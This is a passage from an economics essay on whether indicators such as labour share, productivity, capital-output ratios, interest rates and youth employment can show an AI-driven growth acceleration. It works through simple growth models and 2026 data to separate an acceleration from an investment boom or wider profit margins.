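The lab follows this share in electronics, which makes the machines that AI runs on, and in whichever sector has the highest value. The electronics figure is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any sector is below its peak from earlier this century. High profits on chips would push the electronics figure up even if factories employed as many people as before, so the lack of a rise is more informative.

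Even a network share of 100 per cent would not guarantee growth. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes whether machines can technically reproduce themselves from whether the income they generate can fund it. If a dollar's worth of machines earns 20 cents a year and 5 cents' worth wears out, the owners have to reinvest a quarter of the income just to keep the stock from shrinking.

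### The latest productivity and labour-share figures

Official data for the third quarter of 2026 are stronger than the data behind the July grades. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American non-farm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, another record low.

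The quarterly figure is a poor guide by itself. An annual rate of 4.9 per cent means a rise of 1.2 per cent in three months, and the agency's preliminary estimate of the annual rate was 3.6 per cent. Over the full year productivity rose by 2.4 per cent. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

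Brynjolfsson is more optimistic than his own lab's grades suggest. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his estimate that productivity had grown by 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade. He explains the timing with a J-curve, in which firms' heavy spending on reorganising around a new technology first holds down measured productivity and the gains come later. In a note the same month, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was still missing from the macroeconomic data and that the J-curve might or might not exist.

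The later figures give some support to Brynjolfsson, who had wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. However, a J-curve describes one delayed gain. Even a decade of 2.7 per cent productivity growth would still be consistent with steady growth at a slightly higher rate.

### The dispute over the capital-output ratio

Nordhaus and the lab can both be right about the capital-output ratio, because in the simulated economy the ratio rises when capital is measured in effective terms and falls when it is measured by cost.

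In the CES formula, capital's share of income is a(AK/Y)^ρ. A share can't exceed one, so when σ is above one, effective capital per unit of output (AK/Y) rises towards a ceiling. In the simulated economy used earlier, σ is 1.25 and capital's share starts at one third, so the share can at most triple. Since 1/ρ is 5, AK/Y can rise by a factor of at most 3⁵, or 243.

Capital counted by cost behaves differently. With a fixed workforce, output grows at α(h + growth of K), where α is capital's share and h the rate at which quality improves. Subtracting this from the growth of K gives

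growth of K/Y = (1 − α) × growth of K − αh.

As α approaches one, the first term vanishes in this economy and the ratio falls at rate h.

| Year | Capital's share | Effective capital per unit of output (start = 1) | Capital at cost, in years of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 50% | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 73% | 51 | 1.0 |
| 70 | 92% | 160 | 0.4 |

The equation also supports the lab's other reason for caution, that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is widespread enough to raise output much. When α is one third, the ratio of capital at cost to output rises if the capital stock grows more than half as fast as quality improves. If quality improves by 4 per cent a year and a building boom expands the stock by 6 per cent, the ratio rises by 2.7 per cent a year. The ratio could therefore rise for years before falling.

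Dropping the ratio as a separate test was reasonable, but it is still useful alongside capital's share, because

gross return on capital = capital's share ÷ capital-output ratio at cost.

If capital's share of income rises from 40 to 42 per cent while the capital stock grows from 3 to 3.3 years of output, the return on capital falls from 13.3 to 12.7 per cent, because firms are adding capital faster than the income it earns is growing. If the capital stock instead falls to 2.9 years of output, the return rises to 14.5 per cent, as the accelerating economy requires.

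### Houses, profit margins and data centres

Capital's share of income has the strongest grade of the indicators and the most rival explanations. The economist Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that much of the discussion had wrongly attributed the rise in capital's share to machinery. He found that across large rich countries, capital's share after depreciation had risen since 1948 entirely because of housing. In the rest of the economy, the share had fallen until the 1970s and then recovered. Rents, including the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, are almost entirely capital income, so expensive housing raises capital's share even if machines replace no workers.

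Rognlie also insisted on subtracting depreciation, which matters more as capital shifts towards chips and software. Suppose capital earns 35 out of an output of 100, and 12 of that replaces worn-out equipment. Capital's net share is then 23 out of 88, or 26 per cent. If firms move to shorter-lived equipment, so that capital earns 40 but spends 17 on replacement, the gross share rises by five points but the net share by less than two.

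Housing can't explain much of the latest fall in labour's share, because the official series for business leaves out owner-occupied homes. Higher profit margins are a more likely explanation. If a firm spends 60 dollars on wages and 30 on equipment to make a product it sells for 100, its labour share is 60 per cent. If it raises the price to 110 without losing customers, labour's share drops to about 55 per cent, with the same machines and workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent over the year, while labour costs per unit fell by 0.8 per cent. Those corporations also raised productivity by 5 per cent, so market power may not be why profits rose, but the figures don't show that machines were replacing workers either.

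The information-capital indicators measure how much firms have spent, whether or not the spending was profitable. Information equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to the levels of the early 2000s. The earlier peak came with the dot-com boom, and economic growth did not accelerate afterward. Electricity generation has a similar weakness as an indicator, since servers use power even when they lose money, and firms can run them at a loss for years.

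Software investment figures may err in the other direction and understate automation. National accounts value the programs firms write for their own use at production cost, which is mostly programmers' pay. If AI lets a company write the same code with half the staff, recorded software investment can fall even though more of the work is automated.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of the indicators describe the economy as it is. Interest rates also depend on what people expect, so they could give a warning before growth rises. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, build their argument on the saving rule described earlier, turned round:

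r = d + ηg.

Here r is the real interest rate, d is impatience, η is the preference for steady consumption, and g is the expected growth of consumption. With d at 1 per cent and η at 1, growth of 1 per cent implies an interest rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies a rate of 31 per cent. Expected riches and a serious risk that AI will kill everyone both discourage saving, so rates should rise if investors expect either. Share prices are less useful because the two prospects push them in opposite directions.

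Chow and colleagues find some support for this link in data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters, where countries' real interest rates are higher when expected growth is higher. When they first made the argument, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

A third possibility is that investors think explosive growth is unlikely but far from impossible. If growth explodes, a bond that pays 100 dollars in 30 years is nearly worthless to people who will by then be hundreds of times richer, so its price today depends almost entirely on the futures without explosive growth. A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth therefore lowers the price by about 10 per cent, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the bond's annual yield. The table assumes that real short-term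 rates are 2 per cent in normal times and jump to 31 per cent in ten years if growth explodes.

| Chance of 30% growth starting in ten years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

Low yields show that the market is not confident of explosive growth, but too many other things move yields to tell whether it sees a 5 per cent chance or a 15 per cent chance. The lab's indicator is even weaker as a forecast because it uses the ten-year rate, which in this example hardly responds to growth that starts after ten years.

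Halperin accepts part of this. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He reads it as evidence against growth of 30 per cent any time soon, but says expected growth of 5 per cent would be hard to detect this way.

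### Why real rates have risen

The ten-year real yield has since risen further, reaching 2.91 per cent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The cause is disputed because AI companies and governments have both been borrowing heavily, as Robertson reported in August in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026).

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks attributes high yields to government borrowing, finding that American data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to the budget deficit. His *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) adds a test from November, when fears of tighter rules on data centres sent AI shares down. If AI borrowing were holding yields up, yields should have fallen too, but they barely moved. One week is a small sample, and news about building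 permits may not change what investors expect of the economy in 2040. Still, the result weakens the simplest explanation, that data-centre borrowing drives yields.

EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the year's rise in ten-year yields. All three attribute much of the rise to higher expected short-term rates. Expected inflation had hardly changed. The higher rate expectations could reflect expectations of faster growth, or of large deficits that keep the central bank's rate high.

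Some evidence suggests that news of AI progress pushes interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple version of the theory behind the interest-rate argument, falling yields mean that investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes, which would be a surprising reaction to faster progress.

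A different account depends on who holds the bonds. If AI enriches people who own shares and threatens the wages of everyone else, the second group will want safe savings. When r = d + ηg is applied to that group alone, people who expect their own consumption to shrink by 1 per cent a year will accept an interest rate of zero, however fast total output grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe rate falls to almost zero. The return on shares above that rate rises from 6 per cent to more than 20.

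Uncertainty about growth can have a similar effect. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule that subtracts half of η² times the variance of growth from the interest rate. With d at 1 per cent and η at 2, certain growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 5 per cent. Expected growth of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points implies a rate of only 3 per cent, because people save more to guard against bad outcomes.

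These objections matter more for the rate on safe government debt than for the return on capital, which has to rise in Nordhaus's model because better machines produce more per dollar invested. In Maresca's example the two rates diverge almost completely, so the lab would learn more by also tracking the return on capital.

### A threshold that nobody has crossed

A deeper problem with every indicator fitted to past data is that the data may give no sign of what happens after a threshold is crossed. The clearest example is Trammell and Korinek's model of rising wages, where the threshold is the point at which firms start building worker-replacing machines. All the tests would be negative the year before that point, just as they would have been a century earlier.

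The indicators may be slow to respond even after the threshold is crossed. The next table shows that model's results for the ten years after the threshold, with a fixed workforce, the same saving and depreciation as in earlier examples, and general technology that improves by 1.33 per cent a year.

| | Just before the threshold | Ten years later, machines' cost fixed | Ten years later, cost falling 10% a year |
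|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.0% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Capital's share | 33% | 38% | 65% |
| Gross return on capital | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| Wage growth | 2.0% | 1.3% | −2.2% |

In the middle column, the economy has switched to a form of production that doesn't need people, and growth has risen by a tenth of a percentage point. Capital's share has been rising by about 0.45 points a year, almost exactly the trend Nordhaus found in American data after 2000, so nobody could tell the two economies apart from capital's share alone. If machines keep getting cheaper, the switch becomes obvious within a decade.

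The objection is therefore strong against using indicators that show little change to rule out an acceleration many years ahead, but weaker against using them to judge whether one is under way. The indicators can still help test forecasts of fast growth in the near future. For growth to reach 15 per cent by 2030, capital's share and output would have to change rapidly within four years, and the data would show it.

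Normal year-to-year variation further delays the detection of an acceleration. Suppose the annual growth rate starts at 2 per cent, doubles every 15 years and typically differs from that trend by 1.5 percentage points in any one year. Over the first five years, growth averages about 2.2 per cent, and the rise of 0.2 points is smaller than the random error in a five-year average, which is about 0.7 points. After 15 years, growth has reached 4 per cent and the change is much easier to see.

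### Telling an acceleration from a boom

The cost of having a machine do a whole job, compared with the wage, should change first, but the tracker doesn't include it. Orders for equipment, construction and electricity would change next, and perhaps interest rates. The return on capital and capital's share of income should then rise as firms replace workers, and output growth should rise last. Nordhaus considered faster productivity growth the most important prediction, but it is also among the last to appear.

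Employment in the most exposed jobs might give a fairly early signal too. In payroll records for 25,000 American firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grown by 2 per cent a year in the least exposed. The gap is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. But young workers held only 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the sample, and the gap for workers of all ages is under one percentage point. Other studies attribute part of the pattern to remote work or to trends that began before ChatGPT.

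The trouble with early signs is that an ordinary boom produces many of them as well. Combinations are more informative.

| | Investment boom | Wider profit margins | Acceleration | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information capital's share of capital | Rises | Little change | Rises | Rising |
| Capital's share of income | Little change | Rises | Rises | Rising |
| Return per dollar of capital | Falls | Rises once | Keeps rising | Not in the tracker |
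| Network-adjusted share in electronics | Little change | Rises | Approaches 100% | Flat |
| Productivity growth | Rises for a few years | Little change | Keeps rising | Near its long-run average |

An investment boom and wider profit margins would explain most of the last column. The network share in electronics is flat, which is hard to reconcile with machines already gaining the ability to make other machines, but it would also be flat in an economy that had not yet reached the threshold.

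The return on capital would best distinguish an acceleration from an ordinary boom. In a boom, firms add servers until the return on another one falls, whereas in an acceleration the return on capital rises each year even as the stock grows quickly. Rising profit margins can also increase the return for a while, but margins can't rise forever, and they don't raise output per hour. If the return kept rising for a decade while productivity growth rose in industries that use AI but don't produce it, such as transport and construction, neither a boom nor market power would plausibly explain both.
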